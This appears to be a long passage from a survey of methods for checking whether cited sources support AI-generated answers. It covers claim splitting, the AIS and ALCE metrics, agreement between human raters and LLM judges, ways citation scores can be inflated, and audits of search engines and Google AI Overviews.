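The hardest case is a conclusion that no passage states. "The coach of the 2007 Gamecocks was born in 1945" is the full answer to the question, but supporting it takes both P1 and P2. A checker that reads one passage at a time would reject it. Reading both together would work here, but with a longer chain of reasoning, it could be unclear which step had failed. Wan and colleagues discard sentences that begin with something like "Therefore" before they score an answer, which avoids penalizing a model for reasoning but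 leaves the conclusion unchecked.

### Conclusions that rest on earlier steps

Kwon, Yoon and Hwang (2026), in *SAFE*, deal with such conclusions by tagging every reasoning step. An attribution step takes one fact from one passage. A logical step uses only earlier steps, for example to compare two dates. To create training examples, a large model first wrote a plan with a tag on each step, then carried it out and added an index showing what each step rests on. For the Gamecocks question, the result could look like this:

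| Step | Tag | Index |
|---|---|---|
| 1. According to Passage 1, Steve Spurrier coached the 2007 Gamecocks. | Attribution | Passage 1 |
| 2. According to Passage 2, Steve Spurrier (from step 1) was born in 1945. | Attribution | Passage 2 |
| 3. The coach of the 2007 Gamecocks was born in 1945. | Logical | Steps 1 and 2 |

A reader can compare the first two steps with their passages, then check that the third follows from those steps, so no passage has to contain the conclusion.

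When SAFE answers a new question, one model writes the answer step by step, and a second model, the verifier, checks each step before the next begins. The verifier is an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on about 11,500 examples, many with deliberate errors. It returns an error type, a diagnosis and guidance on what to do next. If the first step gave Spurrier's birth date without establishing that he was the coach, the verifier would label the error "premature attribution" and return guidance to find the coach first. The writing model can retry up to three times.

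Kwon and colleagues tested five writing models, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, on 3,000 questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. Adding a verifier raised average accuracy from 76.7% to 85.6%, a gain they report as 8.8 points before rounding. The gain was largest on MuSiQue, where accuracy rose from 63.9% to 75.6%. Having each model check its own steps instead lowered the average to 75.2%. Two stronger models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4 mini, gained 3.0 and 3.3 points over their best results without SAFE, though on only 300 questions.

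These scores are for the final answer, and checking support may not explain all of the gain. The verifier also suggests the next move after a correct step, so it partly solves the question. It was also trained on questions from the same three datasets. With only the verifier's diagnosis, the Gemma 3 model reached 81.9%, compared with 77.8% without a verifier and 86.2% with the full feedback. About 64% of the errors the verifier caught were procedural, such as repeating a step or going off topic. Kwon and colleagues also removed questions for which a program found no complete path through the passages, including 14% of MuSiQue's validation questions.

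Tags and indices help a reader only if they are correct. Liu, Fu and Wu (2026), in *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning*, asked models to draw up similar structures for 2,417 MuSiQue questions, with a sub-question, an answer and passage numbers for each step, and arrows showing which steps it depends on. Given only the question and the passages, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered 96% of the reference steps and 89% of the dependencies. Llama 3.1 70B recovered 80% of the steps and 61% of the dependencies, but only 34% of the dependencies on four-step questions. Even when given the correct steps to connect, Llama often skipped an intermediate step and drew an arrow straight to the final answer. In the Gamecocks example, this kind of mistake could make the conclusion depend on the wrong evidence even if every passage number were valid.

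### How the size of the pieces changes the score

Suppose an answer has two sentences:

> Steve Spurrier coached the 2007 South Carolina Gamecocks (P1). He was born in 1945 in Miami Beach, won the Heisman Trophy in college and won a national championship as a coach (P2).

The first sentence is one sub-claim, which P1 supports. The second has four sub-claims, and P2 supports all but the one about the championship. If a sentence counts only when all of it is supported, the answer scores 1/2, or 50%. Counting sub-claims instead gives (1 + 3)/(1 + 4), or 80%. Averaging within each sentence first gives (1 + 3/4)/2, or 87.5%. The answer and evidence are the same in all three cases, so a support score is hard to interpret without knowing how it was calculated.

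Equal weights can also give a high score to an answer that gets the user's question wrong. If the championship claim were supported and the birth year were wrong, the answer would still score 80%, even though the user asked for the year.

Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) found in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* that FActScores also depend on the choice of splitter. They applied several splitters to the same biographies, which 12 models had written about 500 people. The splitters produced between 20.0 and 42.3 sub-claims per biography that matched what the text said. The worked examples in the prompt seemed to matter more than the wording of the instruction.

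Wanner and colleagues give the example of a false sentence, "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic," which a good splitter breaks into four sub-claims. If a splitter returns only "Charles Babbage was a mathematician," the sentence gets a perfect score and the error about his nationality goes undetected. If it adds "Charles Babbage was a dancer," the model is penalized for a claim it didn't make. A splitter based on grammar turned a mention of civil rights into the claim that "Rights are civil," and only 86% of its sub-claims followed from the original sentences. Wanner and colleagues recommend first checking every sub-claim against the sentence it came from and discarding any that the sentence doesn't support. This removes invented claims but can't recover missing ones.

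Newer splitters still divide the same answer into different numbers of claims. In *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026), three splitters cut the same 200 GPT-4 answers into 5,198, 10,032 and 10,686 claims. The lowest count came from a system that forces every fact into a subject, a relation and an object. The highest came from one that keeps dates and other conditions inside each claim, so a single wrong year fails the whole claim. The TriQua system records a core fact, attaches the conditions separately and scores each part. On 157 ChatGPT biographies, its scores differed from human scores by 0.082 on average, compared with 0.092 when a wrong condition failed the whole claim. However, all three systems' scores correlated with the human scores at about 0.88 or 0.89, so they ranked the biographies similarly even though they split answers differently.

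Splitting doesn't always make the verdict more accurate. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) cites earlier findings that the benefit varies with the length of the text and the strength of the checker. In the TriQua experiments on short claims that came with their evidence, a strong model did best without splitting. Its F1 was 86.2, compared with 85.9 for TriQua and 83.6 and 81.1 for the other two systems. With a smaller model, the lead of no splitting over TriQua grew to about four points.

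In *AtomCite*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same with 928 claims that cited pages of scanned documents. Checking each claim whole was about 93% accurate with Gemini, Claude and GPT models. Splitting the claims further lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 1.8 points, although the drop for GPT was not statistically significant. They attribute the drop to errors adding up over the parts of a claim, as they do over the steps of a plan, because a claim passes only if all its parts do. Their system therefore checks claims whole and splits them further only when someone needs a more detailed audit.

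## What it means for a passage to support a claim

A checker needs a rule for deciding when a passage supports a claim, whether it checks whole sentences or sub-claims. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) proposed a simple test, which is whether the statement is correct with "According to this passage" in front of it. "According to P2, Steve Spurrier was born in 1945" is correct. "According to P1, Steve Spurrier was born in 1945" is not, because P1 doesn't mention his birth. A statement that passes the test is called "attributable to identified sources" (AIS).

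In the full definition, a statement s, made at time t, is attributable to a set of passages P if a generic hearer would affirm "According to P, s" with a chosen level of confidence. The time matters for a statement such as "Spurrier was born 81 years ago," which P2 supports in December 2026 but won't support a year later. P can contain several passages, so a statement may combine facts from all of them. The definition doesn't set the level of confidence, so two careful people can apply it and reach different verdicts.

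The statement also has to make sense before raters can check it against a source. In an example from Rashkin and colleagues, a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system replies, "he was 25 years old." Raters first decide whether they understand the reply in context. They then check whether the source supports its full meaning, that Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* was released. The source gives only his birth date in February 1943 and the album's release in November 1968, but the reply still counts as supported because a reader can work out his age from those dates.

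Support is easy to confuse with three other things:

- **Truth.** Spurrier did win a national championship as a coach, at Florida, but P2 doesn't mention it, so that statement would be true and unsupported. The reverse can also happen, as with a misprinted birth year. Rashkin and colleagues leave the quality of the source to separate measures.
- **Relevance.** An article about Spurrier's years as a coach is relevant to a question about his life, but it can't support a birth year that it doesn't give.
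- **Shared words.** "Mark Richt was born on April 20, 1945" repeats most of the first sentence of P2, which doesn't support it. "The 2007 Gamecocks lost as often as they won" shares few words with P1, which does support it.

The test also doesn't ask whether the model used the passage, only whether the passage would justify the statement.

### Citation recall and precision

To score a whole answer, an evaluator turns these verdicts into numbers. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the ALCE benchmark and defined the usual measures. ALCE counts each sentence as a statement, or each item if the answer is a list, and allows up to three citations per statement. The verdicts come from TRUE, the entailment model that VeriCite uses as a filter. The function φ(X, s) equals 1 if TRUE classifies statement s as following from the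 text X, and 0 if not.

Citation recall measures whether statements have enough support. If C is the set of passages that s cites, then

recall(s) = 1 if C is not empty and φ(C, s) = 1, and otherwise 0

An answer's recall is the average recall of its statements. A similar score, AutoAIS, named after the AIS test, appears in many papers. *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (2024) describes it as the percentage of sentences supported by their citations.

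Citation precision measures whether the citations are needed or at least useful. A citation c is irrelevant only if it meets both of these conditions:

φ(c, s) = 0 (c doesn't support the statement alone)

φ(C without c, s) = 1 (the other citations support it without c)

A citation scores 1 if its statement has a recall of 1 and the citation isn't irrelevant. Otherwise it scores 0, and precision is the average over all citations in the answer. Here is an example with three statements and five citations:

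| Statement | Citations | Recall | Citations that score 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coach of the 2007 South Carolina Gamecocks was born in 1945. | P1, P2 | 1 | P1 and P2 |
| Steve Spurrier won the Heisman Trophy in 1966. | P2, P3 | 1 | P2 |
| Spurrier won a national championship as a coach. | P2 | 0 | None |

Two of the three statements are supported, so recall is 2/3. Three of the five citations score 1, so precision is 3/5.

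The first statement shows why the rule for irrelevance needs its second condition. Neither P1 nor P2 fully supports it alone. If every citation had to support its statement alone, both would count as errors and precision would fall to 1/5, even though the model cited exactly the right passages. The rule also lets a model cite two passages that each support the whole statement without losing precision. Gao and colleagues wanted to allow this because people often cite more than one source for an important claim, such as medical advice.

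Without the requirement that the statement have a recall of 1, the third statement's citation would score 1. Removing P2 leaves nothing that supports the statement, so the citation doesn't meet the second condition for irrelevance.

The rule still goes wrong when passages overlap. Suppose the first statement also cites P4, which names Spurrier as South Carolina's coach in 2007 but gives no birth date. P1 and P4 can now replace each other, so each is irrelevant by the definition, and only P2 scores 1. Precision for the statement is 1/3, although the statement would be unsupported without both P1 and P4. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that ALCE wrongly penalizes passages that partially support a statement, because TRUE can't detect partial support. They tried prompting ChatGPT to detect it instead, but this worked poorly. Human raters in their study agreed with only 66.1% of ALCE's verdicts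 that a citation was irrelevant.

### Who decides

The "generic hearer" in the AIS definition doesn't exist, so evaluators use trained people, an entailment model, or a language model acting as a judge. To find out whether an automatic verdict can replace a human one, they measure how often the two agree. Raw agreement can mislead, because two raters who accept nearly everything will agree most of the time without reading anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

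kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

In a sample of answers from three systems, ALCE's automatic scores had a kappa with human raters of 0.698 for recall and 0.525 for precision, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. TRUE outputs only yes or no, and much of the disagreement on precision probably comes from partial support. Language models seem to be better judges than entailment models. In *Evaluating Evidence Attribution in Generated Fact Checking Explanations* (2024), their judgments matched human ones much more closely, though they were also given the whole explanation around each sentence, which may have helped.

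*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger comparison from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs. NIST's assessors and GPT-4o judged answers from 45 systems on 36 topics, most of them open-ended questions from search logs. For each sentence, they judged whether the first passage it cited gave full, partial or no support. The assessors worked from scratch on 22 topics, making 6,742 judgments. On the other 14, they saw GPT-4o's label before making each of their 4,165 judgments.

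When the assessors worked from scratch, they chose the same label as GPT-4o 56% of the time. Given how often each side used each label, chance would produce about 34% agreement, so kappa is roughly 0.33. Agreement rose to 72% when the assessors could see GPT-4o's label, but that is weak evidence of better judgment, since people tend to go along with a label they can see. GPT-4o also found support more often, labeling 18% of the pairs judged from scratch as having no support, compared with 35% for the assessors.

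Thakur and colleagues then had another person judge 537 pairs on which GPT-4o and the assessors had disagreed. On the topics judged from scratch, this person matched GPT-4o 51% of the time and the assessors 31%. The researchers take this as a sign that GPT-4o can be a reliable alternative to human judges. The result suggests that GPT-4o wasn't wrong in many of the disagreements, but one extra rater can't settle which side was right. This rater was also lenient, giving half of the pairs full support, so some of the agreement with GPT-4o may come from both being lenient.

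The assessors and GPT-4o made different kinds of mistakes. Assessors sometimes overlooked a fact in the middle of a passage. One answer said that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated, and the assessor chose "no support" even though the passage stated this. GPT-4o sometimes missed the end of a sentence, or chose "partial support" for a passage that was merely on the same theme. Llama 3.1 405B, another language model, agreed with GPT-4o much more than with the assessors. A second model added to a panel of judges may therefore repeat the first one's mistakes instead of catching them.

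Language models are better at ranking systems than at judging single sentences. On the 2024 answers, the system rankings from GPT-4o's scores and the assessors' scores had a Kendall's tau above 0.79. Ignoring ties, that means GPT-4o and the assessors agreed on which of two systems was better about nine times in ten. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern for longer, more complex requests. Across 17 requests, GPT-OSS 120B's ranking was close to the assessors', but it scored almost every system higher. The assessors gave one system a precision of 0.41, while the model gave it 0.68. The model's scores could still be useful for choosing between systems, but they would give a reader far too much confidence in the citations.

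TREC scores support differently from ALCE, giving 1 point for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for no support. Weighted precision divides the total points by the number of judged citations, and weighted recall divides them by the number of sentences, including those without citations. If an answer has one fully supported sentence, one partly supported sentence and one without citations, its weighted precision is 1.5/2, or 0.75, and its weighted recall is 1.5/3, or 0.5. Because TREC judges only the first citation, "Steve Spurrier coached the 2007 Gamecocks and was born in 1945 (P1, P2)" would score half a point under TREC but full marks under ALCE.

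### Agreement in five languages

All of these comparisons used English. *MEMERAG* (Cruz Blandón, Talur and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test for judges in English, German, Spanish, French and Hindi. Five language models used Wikipedia passages to answer questions that people had written in each language rather than translated. Native speakers then judged 2,322 sentences from the answers.

The raters needed a lot of help to agree. In early trials, their agreement was only 0.45 on Gwet's AC1, which also corrects for chance but works better when one label dominates. Cruz Blandón and colleagues then gave them a flow chart and two levels of labels. Raters first decided whether the passages supported a sentence, then why or why not, for instance because the sentence added new information or contradicted a passage. The table shows agreement among five raters on 150 additional questions per language.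 It also shows two judges' accuracy on the main set, averaged over supported and unsupported sentences so that guessing would score 50%.

| Language | Raters' agreement on support | Raters' agreement on the reason | GPT-4o mini | Qwen 2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.83 | 0.41 | 68.4% | 62.5% |
| German | 0.75 | 0.47 | 73.6% | 76.8% |
| Spanish | 0.91 | 0.39 | 69.8% | 71.1% |
| French | 0.72 | 0.53 | 73.7% | 74.4% |
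| Hindi | 0.91 | 0.33 | 74.1% | 75.4% |

People mostly agreed on whether a sentence was supported but agreed much less on why. The judges did worst in English, but the questions differ between languages, so the English set may be harder.

The judges' scores also depended on their instructions. With only a short request to classify each sentence, GPT-4o mini averaged 59.7% across the five languages. Adding the raters' guidelines raised this to 71.6%, while asking it to reason first, without the guidelines, raised it only to 61.4%. Much of what looked like poor judgment apparently came from the model and the raters defining "supported" differently.

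These are small models from 2024, but the problem persists with stronger ones. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) tests an assistant that answers students' questions about university policy. GPT-5.4 scored the answers an average of 1.67 out of 2 for being grounded in their passages, and human raters scored them 1.63. Kappa was only 0.40, so the judge and the raters often disagreed about individual answers, but the differences canceled out in the averages. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.82 between a judge and a legal expert on citations in Chinese research reports. That figure includes whether the cited source exists, which is probably easier to decide than whether it supports a claim.

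### Where raters disagree

Partial support is the hardest category to judge. In the 2024 TREC judgments made from scratch, GPT-4o and the assessors both labeled 11.9% of the pairs as partial support, but GPT-4o labeled another 15.1% as partial support that the assessors labeled as no support. One answer described Taylor Swift as having become "less naive and more discerning" in her choice of partners. The passage quoted someone calling her "way less naive" but contained nothing about her being discerning. GPT-4o's label of partial support looks right here, and the assessor's label of no support looks too harsh.

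Raters also differ on how much general knowledge a reader may add to a source. Rashkin and colleagues give the example of a source that lists the running times of *The Fellowship of the Ring*, *The Two Towers* and *The Return of the King* as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and a claim that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the reader has to know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that all three times are for the theatrical versions. A strict rater could therefore decide that the source doesn't support the claim.

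General knowledge can also lead a rater to approve a citation that contains no evidence for the claim. An answer at TREC claimed that Swift began dating Harry Styles soon after breaking up with Conor Kennedy. The cited text didn't mention Styles, but the assessor still chose full support. Thakur and colleagues suspect that assessors sometimes relied on their memory of the topic. A language model can make the same mistake by relying on its parametric memory, which covers far more topics than any assessor knows.

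A dropped qualifier is easy to miss in a paraphrase. A magazine passage in the TREC data describes an age gap that "reportedly strained" a relationship. An answer that leaves out "reportedly" presents gossip as fact, even if it changes almost nothing else. Cruz Blandón and colleagues count a change in certainty or nuance as unsupported, but their judges were bad at noticing such changes. GPT-4o mini caught 26.7% of 30 French sentences with this fault, compared with 65.6% of contradictions. By contrast, *LegalCiteTrust* gives a citation with a "minor omission" the same score as one that is fully consistent. Both choices are defensible, but anyone comparing scores from the two needs to account for the different rules.

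A study's measured rate of unsupported claims can depend on how strictly the judge treats exaggeration. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2026) had three language models judge the same 11,943 claims, which Gemini 2.5 Pro had made with citations to YouTube videos. The share of unsupported claims ranged from 3.7% to 18.7%, depending on the judge. GPT-5.2 was the strictest, mainly because it labeled more claims as overstated. Of the 102 claims that one human rater checked, GPT-5.2 rejected 12 that the rater had accepted.

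The AIS definition fixes the time of the statement, but it depends on everyone being able to read the same passage and doesn't address sources that have changed or disappeared. Benchmarks avoid this problem by freezing their sources. ALCE uses a copy of Wikipedia from December 20, 2018 for two of its three datasets, and TREC uses a fixed collection of about 113 million passages. Cruz Blandón and colleagues also removed questions whose answers change over time, such as a person's age.

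Live systems don't have this protection. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello left out videos whose details they couldn't retrieve, which is reasonable for studying what Gemini did with the videos it found. But a user who clicks a dead link has no evidence. Suppose 80 of 100 citations support their claims, 10 don't, and 10 lead to pages that no longer open. The score is 80/90, or 89%, if the evaluator leaves out the dead links, and 80% if they count as failures. If a system saved the text it read, a checker could judge the original evidence and see whether the page has changed since.

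### How to get a high score with a bad answer

Copying a retrieved passage is the easiest way to get good citation scores. Gao and colleagues tested two crude methods on ASQA. One returned the top search result as the answer and cited it, and the other returned only the first two sentences of that result.

| Answer | Citation recall | Citation precision | Correctness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
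| Written by ChatGPT from five passages | 73.6 | 72.5 | 40.4 | 66.6 |
| Top passage copied | 99.4 | 99.4 | 35.1 | 20.8 |
| First two sentences copied | 98.7 | 98.7 | 18.9 | 67.2 |

Copying a passage or two sentences as the answer beat ChatGPT by about 25 points on both of ALCE's citation measures. If an evaluator reported only citation scores, both methods would look nearly perfect. But the copied passage did badly on ALCE's fluency measure, which compares the answer with human writing, because its length was unnatural. The two copied sentences were as fluent as ChatGPT's answers but did badly on correctness, because they contained less than half as many of the expected facts.

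Something similar happened at TREC in 2025 without anyone trying to cheat. One entry strung together pieces of retrieved text and then polished the result. NIST's assessors found that its answers were the best supported, with a weighted precision of 0.84. But it included only 6% of the essential information, the least of the 20 entries they checked for this. The entry that included the most, 39%, had a precision of only 0.36. High support is much easier to achieve when an answer includes little information.

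An answer that makes only a few safe claims can get perfect citation recall and precision, and a perfect FActScore, even if it omits important information. Detecting such omissions requires a measure of coverage, which needs a list of what a good answer should contain. For ASQA, ALCE counts how many of the expected short answers appear in the model's answer. For ELI5, a collection of "why" and "how" questions, ALCE takes three sub-claims from a human answer and checks how many follow from the model's answer. TREC's list of essential facts serves the same purpose.

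A model can also cite every passage after every sentence. Citation recall doesn't penalize this, because it measures only whether the cited passages are sufficient together, but citation precision does. For example, "Steve Spurrier was born in 1945 (P1, P2, P3)" has a recall of 1 but a precision of 1/3, since P2 is enough and the other two add nothing. TREC's version of precision wouldn't penalize the extra citations if the model put P2 first, because the assessors never read the second and third citations. In 2024, TREC allowed up to 20 citations per sentence, so a sentence with a perfect score could have had 19 useless citations.

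A developer can inflate the score without changing how the model writes. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest automatic citation recall. On ASQA, this raised recall from 75.3 to 83.9 by the automatic measure, but only from 74.7 to 79.3 according to human raters. The chosen answers were better, but almost half of the apparent gain came from picking answers that TRUE scored too highly. On ELI5, the raters confirmed most of the gain. Recall rose 10.2 points by the automatic measure and 8.9 by theirs.

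## How often cited sources support the answers

In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) found that citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences in answers from four search engines. Of the citations, 74.5% supported the sentence they were attached to. The study sent 1,450 queries to each search engine in February and March 2023, including old Google searches, Reddit questions and essay topics from an Oxford entrance exam. Thirty-four trained workers compared the answers with the cited web pages.

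| Service | Sentences with full support | Citations that support their sentence | Helpfulness (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| perplexity.ai | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |

YouChat often gave no citations, and excluding it would raise the average share of sentences supported by their citations to 65%. The workers still rated its answers the most helpful, though they did so before checking any citations. Bing Chat had the most accurate citations but the lowest rating, which Liu and colleagues suspect is because it copied from its sources. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, for example, it copied statements about biological evolution that its sources supported but that didn't answer the question. These results show that an answer can seem useful and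 have poor citations, but four services with such similar ratings are too few to establish a general rule.

Support also varied by type of question. On average, citations fully supported 63.4% of sentences when the query was a Google search with a short answer on Wikipedia, and 44.3% when it was an Oxford essay topic, which few web pages answer directly.

People took about four minutes to check each cited answer, so later audits mostly use programs. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven language models on 800 medical questions and checked about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers lacked full support, and sources sometimes contradicted the answer. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements had no support, and nearly half of answers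 were not fully supported. Doctors' independent assessments backed up these results.

GPT-4o's unsupported statements were probably concentrated in some of its answers. If each statement independently had a 70% chance of being supported, 49% of two-statement answers and 17% of five-statement answers would be fully supported. Medical answers usually contain more than two statements, yet slightly more than half of GPT-4o's were fully supported.

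An earlier version of the study tested five models, and four of them invented many of their web addresses. According to *Generating Medical Errors*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), the model that searched the web before answering did not have this problem. With search, the main question becomes whether the source supports the statement, rather than whether the source exists.

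### Google's AI Overviews

Google puts AI Overviews, short cited answers written by a Gemini model, above its regular search results. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches between March 13 and April 21, 2026, and received 7,583 overviews. Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, a model from another company, split the overviews into sub-claims and compared each with the text of the cited pages. It gave each of 98,020 sub-claims one of five labels, shown here with examples from the study.

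| Label | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners*. A source states this directly. | 84.6% |
| Vague | The 2026 Oscars will end at about 10:30 p.m. The sources give the start time and the usual length. | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | *Good Grief* is a 2024 film. One source gives 2024 and another gives 2023. | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | Artemis II orbits the Moon. A source explains that it loops around the Moon without entering orbit. | 2.7% |
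| Omitted | Tickets for the Coachella festival are available on AXS. No source mentions AXS. | 7.0% |

Xu and colleagues count the last three labels as unsupported, for a total of 11.0% after rounding. Sources contradicted the sub-claim or disagreed with each other in 4.1% of cases, and the text the program could retrieve didn't address the sub-claim in 7.0%.

These errors were spread over many overviews. Only 41.9% had support for every sub-claim, and 2.7% had support for fewer than half.

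The program didn't read pages from YouTube, Facebook, Reddit and similar sites, although overviews often cite them. If those pages supported every contradicted or omitted sub-claim in the overviews that cited them, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%. That is a very generous assumption, because an overview that cites a YouTube video may still include a sub-claim that didn't come from the video or any other source.

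Changes to the cited pages caused another problem. Only 48.2% of sub-claims about climate had support, mainly because many of these searches were for that day's weather. The program often read the cited pages hours or days after Google generated the overview, when the temperatures had changed, so an accurate report of the morning's temperature could count as an error. The same thing happened with school closings.

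Xu and colleagues describe their measured rate of contradicted and omitted sub-claims as a conservative ceiling for these reasons, but other parts of the method could hide errors. Two people checked how Grok had split 100 overviews into sub-claims. They found only 24 faulty sub-claims out of 1,379, but Grok had also missed 273 facts, which were never checked. Two people also reviewed 100 of Grok's verdicts, 20 for each label, and disagreed with two, both of which were too favorable.

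That is good agreement, but the total could still be quite wrong, because the reviewers checked only 40 of the 87,204 verdicts that accepted a sub-claim. If one in 20 of the 87,204 should have been a rejection, the unsupported share would be above 15% instead of 11%. The two mistakes don't show that the share is this high, since a label of "clear" that should have been "vague" doesn't change the total.

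Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, found much weaker support in Google's overviews on medical questions. They collected overviews for 3,611 HealthBench questions from September 16 to 18, 2026. The 3,474 usable overviews contained 24,060 statements, but the researchers could score only 12,175 of them.

| What happened to the statement | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
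| A cited page supported it | 5,735 | 23.8% |
| No cited page supported it | 6,440 | 26.8% |
| It was factual but had no citation | 4,996 | 20.8% |
| It was a heading or conversational text | 4,271 | 17.8% |
| An unreadable page left the question open | 2,618 | 10.9% |

Cited sources supported 47.1% of the statements that could be scored. In one unsupported case, an overview told a parent whose child had bumped their head to keep the child awake, but none of the cited pages gave that instruction.

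The checker was HallOumi, an 8-billion-parameter classifier, and it was too strict. In a sample of 100 statements, people found support for 67 and HallOumi for 54. They disagreed on 19 statements, and in 16 of those cases people accepted a statement that HallOumi had rejected. HallOumi therefore recognized 51 of the 67 supported statements, or 76.1%, and wrongly accepted 3 of the 33 others, or 9.1%. These error rates allow a correction:

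corrected share = (measured share − false acceptances) / (correct acceptances − false acceptances)

= (0.471 − 0.091) / (0.761 − 0.091) = 0.567

This matches the 56.7% that Agnoli and colleagues report. Because the error rates come from only 100 statements, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 45.3% to 68.6%. Even at the upper end, almost a third of the scored statements would lack support.

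The treatment of unreadable pages also affects the result. A statement counted as supported if any readable cited page supported it. If none did and at least one cited page was unreadable, the statement was excluded. The uncorrected rate would be 56.5% if all 2,618 excluded statements were supported, and 38.8% if none were.

Missing citations may be a larger problem for someone checking medical advice. In total, 327 overviews cited nothing, including 17.6% of those on questions the researchers classed as high-risk. Counting factual statements without citations as failures lowers the corrected share of supported statements from 56.7% to about 40%.

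Agnoli and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 grade the overviews against the physicians' criteria. Overviews with better-supported statements were no more accurate or complete, and overviews without citations scored about as well as those with them. Gemini may have relied on its parametric memory or found matching citations after writing, but the study can't separate these explanations from others, such as outdated web pages.

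### Real papers that don't support the claim

A citation to a scientific paper can look especially convincing because it has an identifier that leads to a real publication. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) describes a model that reported that a COVID-19 vaccine was about 91% effective and cited an identifier from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. The figure was roughly right, and the model named the correct trial in its answer, but the identifier led to a study of eye disease that never mentions a vaccine.

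OpenBioRQ is a collection of 12,553 unsolved research questions. A typical question is whether drugs that act on the brain's waste-clearance system could slow Alzheimer's disease. The models search ten biomedical databases for up to ten rounds before answering. Because these questions have no fixed answers, a good response has to describe the evidence and state what remains unknown.

Jeong checked 4,863 citations from three models with publicly available weights. About 35 of them, or 0.7%, had an invented identifier. GLM-5.1, one of the three models, was also the main judge of whether each real paper supported the claim, based on the paper's title and abstract. This included papers GLM-5.1 had cited itself. Claude Opus 4.7 repeated the check.

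| Model | Citations to real papers | Wrong paper | Wrong paper, according to Claude | Partial support | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 3,342 | 13.1% | 7.6% | 45.8% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3.6 | 1,210 | 20.2% | 13.0% | 49.9% | 29.8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 97 | 56.7% | 64.9% | 39.2% | 4.1% |
| All three | 4,649 | 15.9% | 10.6% | 46.7% | 37.4% |

The total mostly reflects DeepSeek-V4, which supplied 72% of the citations. If each model counted equally, the share of wrong papers would be 30%, but that figure depends heavily on GLM-5.1's 97 citations.

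A citation counts as a "wrong paper" here if the judge found no support in it, even if the paper is on the right topic. The judges read only titles and abstracts, so they could have missed evidence in the full text. When Jeong gave a judge the full text for 149 citations, the share of wrong papers was 16.1%, almost the same as before. In a small check, people without medical expertise found fewer wrong papers, and they agreed with the judges moderately at best. Until experts review the citations, a range of 10% to 16% is more reasonable than the single figure of 15.9%.

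The 46.7% of citations that only partly support their claims matter at least as much, because a reader who follows one will find evidence for part of the claim and may assume that the paper supports the rest. If partial support doesn't count, only 37.4% of the citations pass.

Jeong found that citations were even worse in the benchmark's reference answers, which a language model had written. Nearly all of the cited papers were real, but about 74% of roughly 360 citations didn't support the claims they were attached to. Jeong therefore used these answers only as background when writing grading criteria. An evaluator who treated their citations as correct would penalize models for citing better evidence.

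### Why the audit results can't be ranked

The main results look as if they measure the same thing, but the audits count different units and compare them with different evidence.

| Audit | Source of the answers | Unit | Evidence allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Four search services, 2023 | Sentence | Pages cited by the sentence | 51.5% fully supported |
| Wu and colleagues | GPT-4o with web search | Statement | Sources given with the answer | About 70% supported |
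| Xu and colleagues | Google, spring 2026 | Sub-claim | Any readable page cited in the overview | 89.0% supported |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Google, September 2026 | Statement with a citation | Pages cited by the statement | 56.7% supported, after correction |
| Jeong | Three models that search databases | Citation | Title and abstract of the paper | 37.4% fully supported |

Suppose an answer about Steve Spurrier's career makes ten factual statements. Five have citations that support them. One cites a page that doesn't support it, but another page in the answer's list does. One has no support anywhere, and one cites a page that won't open. The last two have no citations, but pages in the list support them.

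If every statement needs its own supporting citation, the answer scores 5/10 (50%). If we leave out the statements without citations and the one with the dead link, as Agnoli and colleagues would, it scores 5/7 (71%). If any page in the list can support any statement, as in the audit by Xu and colleagues, it scores 8/10 (80%). If the whole answer is scored as one unit, it fails.

Some audits score each source as a whole. *Comparison of ChatGPT-Generated Patient Information on Testicular Cancer Across Two Assessment Periods* (2026) counts each source once, however often the answer cites it, and gives it a single label based on all the claims it is supposed to support. A source that supports nine of the ten claims it is cited for could then be labeled only partly supporting, while an audit of separate claims would record nine successes and one failure.

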